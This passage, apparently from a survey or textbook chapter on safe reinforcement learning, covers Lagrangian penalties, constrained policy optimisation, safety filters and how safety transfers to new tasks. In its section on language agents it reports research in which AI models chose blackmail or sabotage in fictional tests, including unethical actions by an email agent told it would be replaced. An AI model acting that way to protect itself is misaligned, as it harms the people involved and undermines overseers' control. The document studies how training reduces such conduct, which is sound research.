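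$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \ J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

The *multiplier* $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost. At a fixed price, the learning algorithm only has to maximise an ordinary reward, $r - \lambda c$. After each round of episodes it adjusts the price with a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\}.$$

The price rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under.

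Suppose the kitchen arm can fetch a cup in two ways. The quick way earns a reward of 10 and scuffs the table 3 times on average, and the careful way earns 7 and scuffs it 0.5 times. As before, each scuff has a cost of 1 and the budget is 1 per fetch. The quick way is better as long as $10 - 3\lambda > 7 - 0.5\lambda$, which means $\lambda < 1.2$. With a step size of 0.1, a round of quick fetches raises $\lambda$ by 0.2 and a round of careful ones lowers it by 0.05. Once $\lambda$ has passed 1.2, the arm repeats a cycle of about four careful rounds and one quick round. The cost averages 1 over the cycle, but in each round the arm is either over budget or more careful than the budget requires.

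The best policy in this example picks the quick way at random on one fetch in five. Kushwaha and colleagues trace the theory behind this to Eitan Altman's 1999 work, which showed that the best policy under an average budget may have to randomise.

### Why the price oscillates

Unlike in the example, a neural network policy changes slowly during training, and the cost estimates come from episodes already collected. The penalty weight therefore keeps rising for a while after the policy has started to improve, which makes the policy too cautious, and then the weight falls for too long.

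Better cost estimates alone wouldn't fix this. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that, for a fixed policy, the multiplier that minimises the Lagrangian is zero when the cost is below the budget and the largest permitted value when it is above. Updating the multiplier in small steps avoids that jump, but the multiplier can still oscillate because it and the policy react to each other.

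One remedy is to adjust the penalty weight with a *PID* controller, a type used in thermostats. The basic update only adds up past errors. In 2020 Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel added terms for the current error and its trend, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The weight can then start to drop as soon as the cost is clearly falling. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates disturbances and compensates for them. The basic and PID updates are special cases of this method.

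Yu and colleagues instead set the penalty coefficient by solving a small optimisation problem after each batch of episodes. Their formula adds the average cost to a second average that counts high-reward episodes more heavily, and the coefficient becomes positive when the sum exceeds the budget. The coefficient can therefore rise before the policy exceeds the budget, for example when the most rewarding episodes are also the most dangerous. On HASARD, a benchmark in which the agent acts on first-person images, their method beat the average human reward in 6 of 18 settings and stayed within the cost budget in all six.

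These controllers are harder to tune when there are several constraints. *LOCU* (2026) tried the PID method on a task with multiple constraints, and only a narrow range of settings kept the constrained quantities steadily near their limits. Designers who want safety in every state, instead of on average, can train a network that outputs a separate penalty weight for each state. But this makes the oscillation worse, according to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), partly because the network may wrongly assign high weights to safe states near a hazard.

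### Constrained Policy Optimization and what replaced it

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, solves a small constrained problem at each update instead of slowly adjusting a penalty weight. It maximizes the estimated gain in reward subject to two limits: the estimated cost must stay within the budget, and the new policy must stay close to the old one. The second limit is called a *trust region* because the estimates come from the old policy's episodes and are reliable only near that policy. If a step would still exceed the cost budget, the algorithm shortens it.

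Kushwaha and colleagues give the resulting guarantee. If the old policy met the budget, the new one satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the trust region and $\epsilon$ measures how much the new policy's actions can raise or lower the expected cost in any one state. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, the new policy may exceed the budget by at most 1.3. With a discount factor of 0.99, which is more usual for long tasks, the permitted excess is 140. If no single step can cost more than 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100 anyway, so in this case the bound rules nothing out.

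CPO was the first general-purpose algorithm with a guarantee of this kind, but it is slower and more complicated than ordinary training. Most researchers now combine the Lagrangian with a standard learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Like CPO, PPO keeps updates small, but it does so by simpler means and needs only small changes to become PPO-Lagrangian. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) calls the Lagrangian the dominant approach to safe reinforcement learning, and SafeVLA already applies it to general-purpose robot policies.

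### One budget for many tasks

A multi-task policy normally maximises its average reward over the training tasks. If the designer also averages the cost, one task can use up the budget of another. Suppose the arm fetches sponges and knives equally often, at an average cost of 0.2 per sponge and 1.8 per knife. The overall average is

$$0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 1.8 = 1.0.$$

This meets a budget of 1.0, so the price stops moving and training has nothing left to correct, although fetching knives costs almost twice the budget. Training may well end up here, because a single price shifts cost to wherever it buys the most reward. Then the arm goes to a restaurant kitchen, where 90% of the requests are for knives. The policy is the same as before, but its average cost is now

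$$0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 1.8 = 1.64.$$

A separate cost limit for each task solves this part of the problem. If the average cost of every task is at most 1.0, the average cost of any mixture of them is too. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define multi-task safety this way in *CDCP*, and their experiments include a case where the overall average was within the limit but some tasks exceeded it. They trained policies on nine tasks in a driving simulator, combining three kinds of road with three traffic densities, and set a cost limit of 25 for each task. An existing single-task method that they adapted to many tasks had an average cost of 22.2, but its averages on the three easy-road tasks were 37, 33 and 31. Their own method averaged 23.1 and exceeded the limit on only one task, with 25.2.

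Separate budgets don't help with a tenth task that wasn't in training, because the reward and the cost in the training objective are both sums over the training tasks. Suppose two policies behave identically on all of these, but one of them waves the knife around when a user asks the agent to sharpen it, which no training task involved. Both policies have the same reward, cost and multipliers, so the objective has the same value for both. Training does change what the policy does on new tasks, because all tasks share one network, but the objective doesn't measure whether the change is for the better. Safe behaviour on new tasks therefore depends on how the network generalises. This argument applies to every method in this section.

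Testing can provide some of the missing assurance. In *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) draw tasks at random, run a finished policy several times on each, and calculate a lower bound on the share of all such tasks, including untested ones, on which it performs well enough. The bound allows for chance in both the choice of tasks and the runs. One demonstration used 250 tasks, with 1,000 runs of each, for a confidence level of 99%. However, the bound holds only if new tasks come from the same distribution as the tested ones, so it no longer applies after a move from the home kitchen to the restaurant, even if no single request is new.

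### Imitating a safe teacher

A policy can also learn safety by copying a teacher, which can be a person, a slow planning program, or a policy with a filter. The designer records which action the teacher takes in each of many states, and trains the network to reproduce it. This training needs no reward or penalty, but the network never copies the teacher exactly. A small error can take the network into a state that the teacher never visited, where it has no example to follow.

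Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, measured how much safety is lost when a network learns by copying a teacher. Their teacher, a planning program that drives a simulated race car, broke the safety limits in 31 of 120 test runs, mostly by leaving the track, and in none once they added a filter. A network that copied the filtered teacher still broke the limits in 24 of 360 runs (6.7%) when it drove without a filter. Ordinary copying treats an error towards the edge of the track the same as an equally large error towards the middle.

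Cao and Borrelli's method alternates between one training step that moves the network's actions towards the teacher's and several that move them towards the nearest action the filter would allow. This reduced unsafe runs to 7 of 720, or 1.0%, without slowing the car down. Most of the benefit came from the training data. The network drives part of the time during training while the teacher labels the states it reaches, and a safer network reaches more useful states. A new network trained only to copy the teacher, using data from one of these safer training runs, was unsafe in 13 of 360 test runs, compared with 110 of 360 for a network trained on data from an ordinary training run.

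Their theoretical guarantee covers only states in the training data, and some of its assumptions fail in racing, so they still recommend a run-time filter as a fallback. The work covered a single task on a single track. On a new task, the network has to infer what the teacher would have done, and the training error doesn't measure how well it does this because it covers only recorded demonstrations.

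### Ending the episode on failure

A simpler method is to end the training episode as soon as the agent does something unsafe, usually with a large penalty. Kushwaha and colleagues describe this as a way to express rules that must hold at every step. The agent loses all the reward it could still have earned, which discourages unsafe actions without a separate budget.

The arm's loss from a failure depends on the task's rewards. Suppose the arm can expect another 100 points in an episode, and a shortcut over the laptop would gain it 2 points at a 1% risk of a failure that ends the episode. With a penalty $H$, the expected loss is $0.01 \times (100 + H)$. Without a penalty, that is 1 point, so the arm still gains on average by taking the shortcut. It loses on average once $H$ exceeds 100. On another task where the same shortcut gains 10 points, the penalty would have to exceed 900. If the reward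 is instead $-1$ for every second until the cup arrives, ending the episode early can be an advantage. With a penalty of 20, the arm scores $-20$ by dropping the cup at once and $-30$ by delivering it carefully in 30 seconds.

A single penalty used for many tasks can be far too weak for some and needlessly strong for others. The agent also never practises what to do after a mistake, because the mistake ends the episode. On a new task, it must predict which actions lead to failure without ever having failed at that task.

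### The task and the budget as inputs

Ordinary constrained training fixes the budget, so changing it requires retraining. Some recent methods make the budget an input, so a user can ask for the same task at lower risk. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) adds the remaining budget to the state, as does the probabilistic shield that tracks a risk budget. A learned critic estimates the lowest cost still achievable after each action, and the policy learns to choose among the actions whose estimated cost fits within the remaining budget.

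Guan and colleagues condition one policy on both task and budget. Their method is *offline*, meaning that the policy learns from recorded driving, so it doesn't have to crash a car to learn to avoid crashes. They train a diffusion model, a type of network used in many image generators, to produce short sequences of actions. Its inputs are the recent states, a written description of the task, a short example of good driving on that task, and the total reward and cost over the rest of the recorded drive. At run time, the designer replaces these last two numbers with a high reward and the cost that is still allowed.

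After training at a limit of 25, the model averaged a cost of 29.3 when Guan and colleagues set the budget to 30, 19.9 when they set it to 20, and 1.3 when they set it to zero. The budget is not a guaranteed limit, because the model can keep within it only as well as it can predict the cost of its actions.

Guan and colleagues also tested the policy on three tasks that they had left out of training. It stayed within the limit on two and close to it on the third. But the new tasks used the same three kinds of road with denser traffic, so they were closer to a new environment than to new tasks. The model also again received an example of good driving for each. Without one, the policy would have to infer from the description alone which actions keep the cost low.

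Policies of this type can also fail when given new budgets. According to *CORMA* (2026), they can handle a single budget that they haven't seen before. But when several budgets changed at once, the Constrained Decision Transformer, a standard policy of this type, severely violated its limits on combinations that the training data didn't cover.

### Examples for language agents

Language agents rarely have a cost function. Nobody can write a formula for how bad it is to save a customer's phone number without asking, so developers use examples, comparisons and graders.

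In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce good responses. For the office agent, these might include refusing to export a customer list to a stranger and asking for approval before saving a phone number. The examples must also include harmless tasks carried out in full, or the agent learns to refuse too much. According to *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), the AgentAlign method combines both kinds of examples.

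*Deliberative alignment*, introduced by researchers at OpenAI, adds reasoning to the training examples. As *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains, each training prompt belongs to a safety category with its own written policy. A model given the policy writes out its reasoning and a response. The model in training then learns to produce both without seeing the policy, so it has to absorb the rules.

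Safety training can work much better when the examples explain the reasons for good behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional tests where they acted as agents. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of chat without tools. The researchers think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation well, a model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including stories about rogue AI. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in situations very similar to the tests, and its rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the model's values and ethical reasons, the rate fell to 3%.

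Training on chats in which the model advises users on their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on a set 28 times the size that imitated the tests. So chat can teach a model something about acting with tools, even though the original chat training had not taught it enough. On a new task, a model trained on examples without explanations has to work out which feature of the situation made the example responses right. An explanation states that feature, though the model still has to recognise it in the new task.

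### Preferences

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better than the other. The common method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the better and worse responses, $\pi_0$ is the model before this training, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model makes the better response more likely, and the worse one less likely, than they were under $\pi_0$. For an agent, a response can be a series of tool calls.

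*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether safety gains last through later training in four models that had already gone through safety training. As agents, all four scored poorly on safety at first. Preference training on safety improved their scores, and 84% of the gain remained after further training on helpfulness alone. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the gain carries over to new tasks. If the preferred response asks for permission and the rejected one doesn't, the two usually also differ in length and tone, and the preference label doesn't identify which difference mattered.

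### Reinforcement learning against written rules

In the third approach, the agent tries a task and a grader, usually another language model, scores the attempt against written rules. *RUBAS* (2026) gives each training task its own list of criteria and lets the agent attempt the task several times with real tool calls. The algorithm then compares each attempt's score with the average. If four attempts score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the average is 0.5, so the first becomes more likely and the last less likely. If all four contain the same mistake and get the same score, the agent learns nothing from them. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) also scores whole attempts, which lets the agent learn when to make a safety check as well as whether to refuse.

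The rules can also be general. Anthropic trains its models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document about their intended values and behaviour. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) adapted it into a shorter set of rules and had a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters train itself. The model wrote pairs of dilemmas that differed in one decisive fact, such as whether someone had given permission, and criteria for a good response to each. It then graded its own answers. The reward for each answer was the share of criteria it met multiplied by the share of sections in the general rules that it followed.

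The model was trained only on single-turn chat, but it also became safer as an agent. In a test where an email agent learns that it will be replaced, the rate of unethical actions fell from 79% to 9%. The model's score for carrying out harmful requests with tools fell from 22.6 to 14.9 out of 100. When the general rules were the only reward, that score instead rose to 26.7, which suggests that broad principles were not enough without criteria for specific cases. On harmful requests, supervised training on the model's own best answers did about as well as reinforcement learning. In the email test it did better, reducing the rate of unethical actions to 4%.

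Written rules cover far more situations than a list of examples, and these results show that the rules can affect behaviour well beyond the training tasks. But the grader still scores only attempts at training tasks, which doesn't fully determine how the model behaves on other tasks. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different sets of rules, then fine-tuned both on the same examples. The models could still generalise to different values.

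Developers can also supply the rules at run time. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) argues that a model that has memorised one fixed set of rules is inflexible, because rules differ between applications and change over time. Its method has the model reason about the current rules before it answers. The office agent would not have to infer a new customer's privacy rules, but it would still have to work out what they require at each step of a task it has never done.

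## Theory: can safety be separated from skill without loss?

A filter limits the actions a policy can take, so engineers often expect it to reduce performance. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) listed the effect of filtering on optimality and convergence among the open questions. Two months later, Oh and colleagues proved that a filter does not reduce performance in the long run if it blocks only the actions it must block for safety and the policy trains with it in place.

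### The theorem

Oh and colleagues start from a problem that tolerates no failures at all:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr(s_t \notin F \text{ for all } t) = 1.$$

In any state $s$ of the maximal safe set, the safe actions $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ are those that can lead only to states in that set. A policy that takes only safe actions never fails, but taking any other action creates some chance of failure.

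A least-restrictive filter $\phi(s,a)$ returns $a$ if it is already safe in state $s$, and a safe replacement otherwise. Oh and colleagues treat this filter as part of the environment, which they call the *filtered environment*. The policy proposes an action, the filter executes a safe one, and the policy receives the reward and next state resulting from the executed action. For example, if the filter prevents collisions with a wall, the policy only observes that moving forward has less effect near the wall.

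The theorem makes three claims about learning in the filtered environment:

- Safe learning: the agent never fails, during training or afterwards, whatever policy it is running.
- Convergence: a learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments with fixed rules and bounded rewards also converges in the filtered one.
- Optimality: if a policy comes within 0.01, say, of the best value in the filtered environment, then that policy and the filter together come within 0.01 of the best policy that never fails.

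"Without loss" therefore means performing as well as the best safe policy. If the quickest route for delivering a cup of water passes over a laptop and sometimes ends in a spill, a robot arm with a safety filter will be slower than one that ignores the risk, as any safe arm would be.

### Why nothing is lost

A policy that never fails proposes only safe actions, which the filter does not change, so it earns the same return with the filter as without it. The best value achievable with the filter is therefore at least as high as the best value among policies that never fail.

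When any policy, even an unsafe one, runs in the filtered environment, the agent executes only safe actions, so the policy and the filter together form a safe policy with the same reward. The best filtered value therefore can't be higher than the best safe value, and the two must be equal.

Oh and colleagues write this as an equation between two Bellman updates:

$$\max_{a}\big\{r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big\} \;=\; \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\big\{r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big\}.$$

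On the left, the policy chooses any action and the filter turns it into a safe one. On the right, the policy chooses directly among the safe actions. The same actions can be executed in both problems, so their optimal values are equal.

This argument holds whichever safe action the filter substitutes. A fully trained policy can propose the best safe action itself, so a filter that always brakes leads to the same optimum as one that picks the nearest safe action. The choice of substitute still matters while the policy is learning, or when the filter is added to a finished policy without retraining.

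*Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) bounds how much return a finished policy can lose when a filter is added. The bound uses the same formula that limits how far Constrained Policy Optimization may exceed its budget, so it is just as weak for long tasks. In place of the trust region's size, the formula uses a measure of how far the filter shifts the policy's action probabilities. That measure becomes infinite if the filter ever executes an action that the policy would never have chosen. If the policy always picks the same action in a given state, every override makes the measure infinite. The theory is therefore of little use to a designer who adds a filter to a finished policy.

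### What this means for many tasks

The safety half of the proof does not use the reward, and the optimality half holds for any reward, so one filter can serve any number of tasks as long as the dynamics and the failure set stay the same.

For unseen tasks, however, the theorem guarantees much more about safety than about skill. Safe learning holds for every policy, even when the request is unlike any in its training. The kitchen arm, asked to whisk eggs for the first time, will stay out of the failure set as reliably as when it fetches a cup. Optimality holds only where training has come close to the optimum, and nobody trained the arm to whisk. It may propose one unsafe action after another, and the filter may spend the whole time braking, so that the eggs never get whisked.

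### The test in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem with a simulated two-wheel-drive car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In the Goal task, the car drives to a fixed target among four pillars inside a square wall. In the Circle task, it gets more reward the faster it drives along a circle, and it must not cross the surrounding wall.

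The car has 72 sensor inputs in one task and 40 in the other, far too many for an exact filter. So Oh and colleagues trained a fallback policy and a neural network that estimates the safety value, and built two filters from them. The value-based filter compares the network's estimate with a threshold. The simulation-based filter is a predictive filter that checks whether the fallback could still bring the car to a safe stop within 100 steps.

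They trained task policies under each filter with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common learning algorithm. They compared these with CPO and plain SAC, which had no filter but ended the episode after a violation. Each method ran with five random seeds, and the main comparison covers 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

Only the simulation-based filter prevented every violation, in both tasks and with all five seeds. The value-based filter let some through, though fewer than CPO or plain SAC. On Goal, both filtered policies earned about as much reward as plain SAC, while CPO earned far less and caught up only with much more training. On Circle, the policy with the simulation-based filter learned fastest and earned clearly more reward than the rest. As an explanation, Oh and colleagues suggest that fast driving often leads to the wall, so the filter kept the car from wasting its training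 on crashes.

These results fit the theorem, but the count of zero covers only the training of the task policy. The safety network and the fallback had already trained for 2 million simulated steps, at least 13 times as many as the task policy. The filter also predicted what would happen in a simulated world by simulating it, and no robot in a kitchen has such an accurate model. The experiment also did not test whether one filter can work for many tasks. Goal and Circle have different obstacles and sensors, so each needed its own filter, and the value-based filter also had a different threshold in each.

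### Filters that are too cautious or too lenient

The optimality claim needs a filter that is exactly least restrictive, and almost nobody has one. Suppose the kitchen arm gets a reward of 1 for delivering a cup of water, discounted by a factor of 0.9 for each step it takes. It has three routes:

- over the laptop, in 3 steps, with a spill and no reward one time in a hundred
- through a narrow gap between the laptop and the wall, in 4 steps, safely
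- around the whole table, in 10 steps, safely

A least-restrictive filter blocks only the laptop route. An over-cautious filter requires a wider margin, so it also blocks the gap. An overly lenient filter misjudges the laptop route as safe and blocks nothing.

| Filter | Best route left | Value | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | Gap, 4 steps | $0.9^4 = 0.66$ | Yes |
| Over-cautious | Around the table, 10 steps | $0.9^{10} = 0.35$ | Yes |
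| Too lenient | Over the laptop, 3 steps | $0.99 \times 0.9^3 = 0.72$ | No |

Under the over-cautious filter, the arm is still safe and its training converges, but to a policy worth about half as much. More training can't help, because the filter blocks the better route.

The size of the loss depends on the task. If the user wants a sponge that lies next to the arm, the gap doesn't matter and the same filter causes no loss. An engineer who tested only sponge requests would conclude that the filter never reduces performance. Good performance with a filter on familiar tasks is therefore weak evidence of good performance on new ones, even though the filter still keeps the agent safe there. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* calls for ways to diagnose whether excess caution comes from the choice of safety function, from coarse calculation or from approximation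 errors.

The lenient filter is more dangerous than its error rate suggests, because training steers the policy towards unsafe actions that the filter allows. The laptop route earns the highest reward, and the reward has no safety term, so nothing discourages that route once the filter allows it. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes this problem in filters that are still learning. If such a filter wrongly passes some unsafe actions, the policy can get stuck proposing actions with a high reward and a high risk. A filter that seldom errs on randomly chosen actions could therefore err often on the actions of a policy trained with it.

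### The remaining assumptions

Every training episode must begin inside the maximal safe set. From a state outside it, no policy is guaranteed to avoid failure, so no filter can meet the definition. A robot that someone has just shoved hard may be in such a state.

The theorem also requires the maximal safe set to contain at least one state. The set may be empty, as on the slippery floor, if engineers model motor noise with a bell curve, which puts no upper limit on the noise. The theorem therefore suits models in which disturbances have a known maximum.

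The dynamics, the rewards and the filter must not change over time. A much heavier pan changes the dynamics, and a filter that learns alongside the policy changes the environment the policy is learning in. The filter must also have access to the true state, but a kitchen arm can only estimate it from camera images.

Finally, the convergence claim is about the long run. It only carries over guarantees that the learning algorithm already has, and few methods for training large neural networks have any. Oh and colleagues do not establish how fast the policy learns, and filtering can slow learning by leaving the policy without a signal about which of its proposals were unsafe.

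### When the failure set depends on the task

A change of task can also change what counts as failure. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm that sweeps small objects across a table. In one task, it must keep the objects out of a certain region. In the next, it must collect them in that region and keep them out of another. A filter built for the first task makes the second impossible, and so does a filter that forbids both regions as a precaution.

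The theorem still holds for each failure set separately, but one calculation no longer covers all tasks. The designer must either compute a new filter for each constraint or train one that generalises to constraints it was not trained on.

Agrawal and colleagues let the user specify the constraint with a picture of the outcome to avoid. They trained a single filter by treating any image in its training data as a possible constraint. In 30 sweeping movements on a real robot arm, the objects came too close to the forbidden region less than 2% of the time. The filter also detected a forbidden region between two others, which three separate filters with fixed constraints all missed. But it can adapt only to images like those it was trained on, so this is evidence only about constraints that fall between known ones.

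*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* tests constraints in words, such as "avoid the milk box", on simulated robot arms. In a grasping task, a controller that ignored the constraint hit a forbidden object in 76% of runs. A separate camera-based filter for each object reduced this to 56%, and a single filter that took the constraint as input reduced it to 46%. But task completion fell from 100% of runs to 54% with the separate filters and 40% with the single filter. In a wiping task the separate filters were safer, with collisions in 58% of runs, against 72% for the single filter and 84% for no filter. The controllers hadn't trained with any filter, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they would keep their skill.

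The researchers then steered the arm towards an object that the constraint either named or left out. With familiar objects, the arm touched the target in 26% of runs when the constraint named it and 74% when it did not, so the filter clearly responded to the words. With new objects, the figures were 52% and 60%, so the filter hardly distinguished between named and unnamed objects. Transfer was better for constraints on which coloured block to grasp next. With three blocks, the arm grasped them in the right order in 80% of runs with familiar colours and 82% with new ones, but with four blocks the share fell from 64% with familiar colours to 44% with new ones.

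Somebody also has to decide, for each new instruction, which states are failures. The same study asked eleven vision-language models whether images of a robot at work showed a violation of a stated constraint. The most accurate model recognised 95% of the harmless images but only 56% of the violations. A filter that learned its failure set from these answers would allow too many violations, even if the rest of it worked well.

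### What survives when the filter is learned

*FAITH* applies the theorem directly to a perfect filter, but notes that this does not guarantee the same for the filter it trains. It also measures the difference in a problem simple enough to have an exact solution. A point moves along a line with limited acceleration. It must stay within 1 unit of the centre, but its reward grows as it approaches a spot 2 units from the centre, so the best safe policy goes right up to the limit.

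| Controller | Return | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact best safe controller | −219.4 | 100% |
| Policy trained with an exact filter | −219.4 | 100% |
| Policy trained with a learned filter | −220.6 | 100% |
| Learned filter, policy not trained through it | −230.5 | 97.5% |

In the second row, a policy trained with an exact filter performs as well as the exact solution, as expected from the theorem. Learning the filter as well lowers performance by about 0.6%. Training the policy without the filter lowers performance by about 5% and reduces safety somewhat.

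FAITH's filter also worked on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that had to walk while staying out of a protected area, such as the space around a person. The robot entered the area in 2 of 4,096 runs, compared with about a fifth of runs without a filter, and kept 97% of the unfiltered return. In a harder test, the robot received a push at the start, which sometimes put it in a state where none of the tested methods could keep it out of the area. The perfect filter is undefined in those states, but FAITH's filter moves towards the action with the least predicted harm. It kept 85% of the pushed runs safe, compared with 22% without a filter. The return fell by about a third, partly because the robot sometimes fell over to avoid the area.

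Goodall and Belardinelli replace the requirement of zero failures with a limit $\delta$ on the probability of failure. Their shield allows the task policy's action at step $t$ only if the risk of taking it and then following the fallback policy is below a small limit $\delta_t$. These step limits add up to at most $\delta$. They conclude that the agent stays safe with probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever the task policy does. The fallback policy only needs to be safe enough at the start, even if a safer one exists.

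Their proof leaves out the risk the agent faces under the fallback before the task policy first acts. Suppose the risk budget $\delta$ is 5% and the agent starts on a slippery patch with an unavoidable 4% risk. The fallback gets it across, and the shield then allows the task policy further risks that add up to nearly 5%. This meets all the conditions of the theorem, yet the total risk is close to 9%. A designer can fix this by subtracting the starting risk from the budget, and the problem does not arise if the agent starts somewhere safe.

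The guarantee is available from the first step of training only if the designer knows all the transition probabilities. If the agent estimates them from experience, it must first try every action in every state a number of times that grows in proportion to

$$\Big(\frac{H}{\delta'}\Big)^2 |S|,$$

where $H$ is the number of steps within which danger shows itself, $\delta'$ is the error allowed in the estimated risk, and $|S|$ is the number of states. With 100 states, $H=10$ and $\delta'=0.01$, that is 100 million tries of each action in each state, leaving aside constant and logarithmic factors. Those tries include the dangerous actions. For problems with images or continuous states, the guarantee depends on a neural network having learned an accurate enough model.

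Goodall and Belardinelli also prove convergence, but only to the best policy under the step limits, which can be stricter than the overall limit. The probabilistic shield that makes a risk budget part of the state has a stronger theorem, because it preserves the best policy under the overall limit. Yet when Goodall and Belardinelli compared the two in four small environments, their shield got more reward in all of them, for example 26.3 against 19.0 in one, and both met the risk limit up to sampling error. The budget method keeps the best policy available, but training may not find it, because the agent has the harder task of learning how to share out its risk as well as what to do.

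*Turning Safety into Competence* extends the separation to two-player games. In its main test, two simulated four-legged robots start at opposite ends of a field and race to each other's touchdown line. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by being the only one to switch. The theorem shows that if both players have perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game when both players are limited to safe policies. The theorem doesn't cover an opponent who is willing to risk a fall.

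With learned filters, robots trained this way were safe in 90% of games and won 76.5%, more than any of eight alternatives. Four of these were ordinary methods of safe training, and the other four were the same methods with the filter added afterwards. In the symmetric race, adding the filter raised the share of safe games by up to 22 percentage points and changed the win rate by no more than 7. In a version with an attacker and a defender, adding the filter cut one method's win rate from 68% to 46%, while its share of safe games stayed at about 69%. It is still unknown how far an imperfect filter can move the players from equilibrium.

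### Why language models are different

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filters outside a language model cannot be enough to make it safe. These filters have very different information from those in the separation theorem and compute very different things, so the two results are less opposed than they sound.

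Oh and colleagues' filter has access to the full state, every possible result of each action, and a predefined failure set. The theorem assumes that such a filter exists and puts no limit on the computation needed to build or run it.

Ball and colleagues give their filter for incoming requests less computing power than the model and no access to the model's internal workings. They consider this the realistic case, since anyone with a trustworthy filter as capable as the model could use the filter instead of the model. Their filter for the model's answers may have more computing power than the model, but it has to judge harm that is hard to recognise. Both results require the filter to let harmless cases through, so it cannot simply block everything.

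The two can therefore both be true. A robot's filter doesn't need to understand the policy, because a given joint velocity has the same physical effect whatever network proposed it. But the harm in a piece of text may depend on who reads it and what they do with it. Ball and colleagues also prove only that some models defeat text filters, not how often a filter would fail on an ordinary model.

The office agent takes both sorts of action. A command to delete a customer record has a known effect on the database, and a few lines of code can check it without any information about the model, so this action nearly meets the assumptions of the separation theorem. When the agent writes a business plan or a long program, nobody can list the harmful versions in advance, and the filter's situation is much closer to the one Ball and colleagues describe. The more freedom an agent has to write and run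 its own programs, the fewer of its actions the separation theorem covers.

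## Theory and matching experiments: does learned safety carry over to new tasks as well as skill does?

A policy with learned safety has to work out from each new request both how to do the task and how to do it safely. In May 2026, Slutzky and colleagues published a theorem and three experiments which suggest that safety is harder to generalise than skill. They argue that safe behaviour depends on the task in a more complicated way than ordinary behaviour does, so a policy learns less from its training tasks about how to be safe on new ones.

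### One system, two controllers

The theorem concerns a *linear dynamical system*, one of the simplest models in control theory. Its state $x_t$ is a list of numbers that changes at each step according to

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + D w_t.$$

Here $u_t$ is the action and $w_t$ is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind. The fixed matrices $A$, $B$ and $D$ determine how the current state, the action and the disturbance each affect the next state.

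The task is a matrix $Q$ in the reward:

$$r_t = -x_t^\top Q x_t - u_t^\top R u_t.$$

The first term penalises deviations from zero, and $Q$ determines how much each deviation matters. The second term penalises effort, and its matrix $R$ is the same for every task.

If the disturbances are random and average out to zero, the best policy is the linear-quadratic regulator, which multiplies the state by a fixed matrix, $u_t = K x_t$. Slutzky and colleagues write this matrix as $K_{\text{unsafe}}(Q)$ because it doesn't guard against unusually harmful disturbances. Their safe controller, $K_{\text{safe}}(Q)$, assumes that an adversary chooses the disturbances to do as much damage as possible, within a limit on their total size. It gets the best reward achievable in that worst case, a property known as $H_\infty$-robustness. Safety in the theorem therefore means robustness to worst-case disturbances,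 and the system has no forbidden states.

The student learns by imitation. It is trained on the correct matrix $K$ for many tasks and must then produce the correct $K$ for a new $Q$. The theory assumes that the student has learned the training tasks perfectly, so any error on a new task is a failure to generalise.

### How fast the right controller changes

The *Lipschitz constant* of a mapping is the largest change in its output per unit of change in its input:

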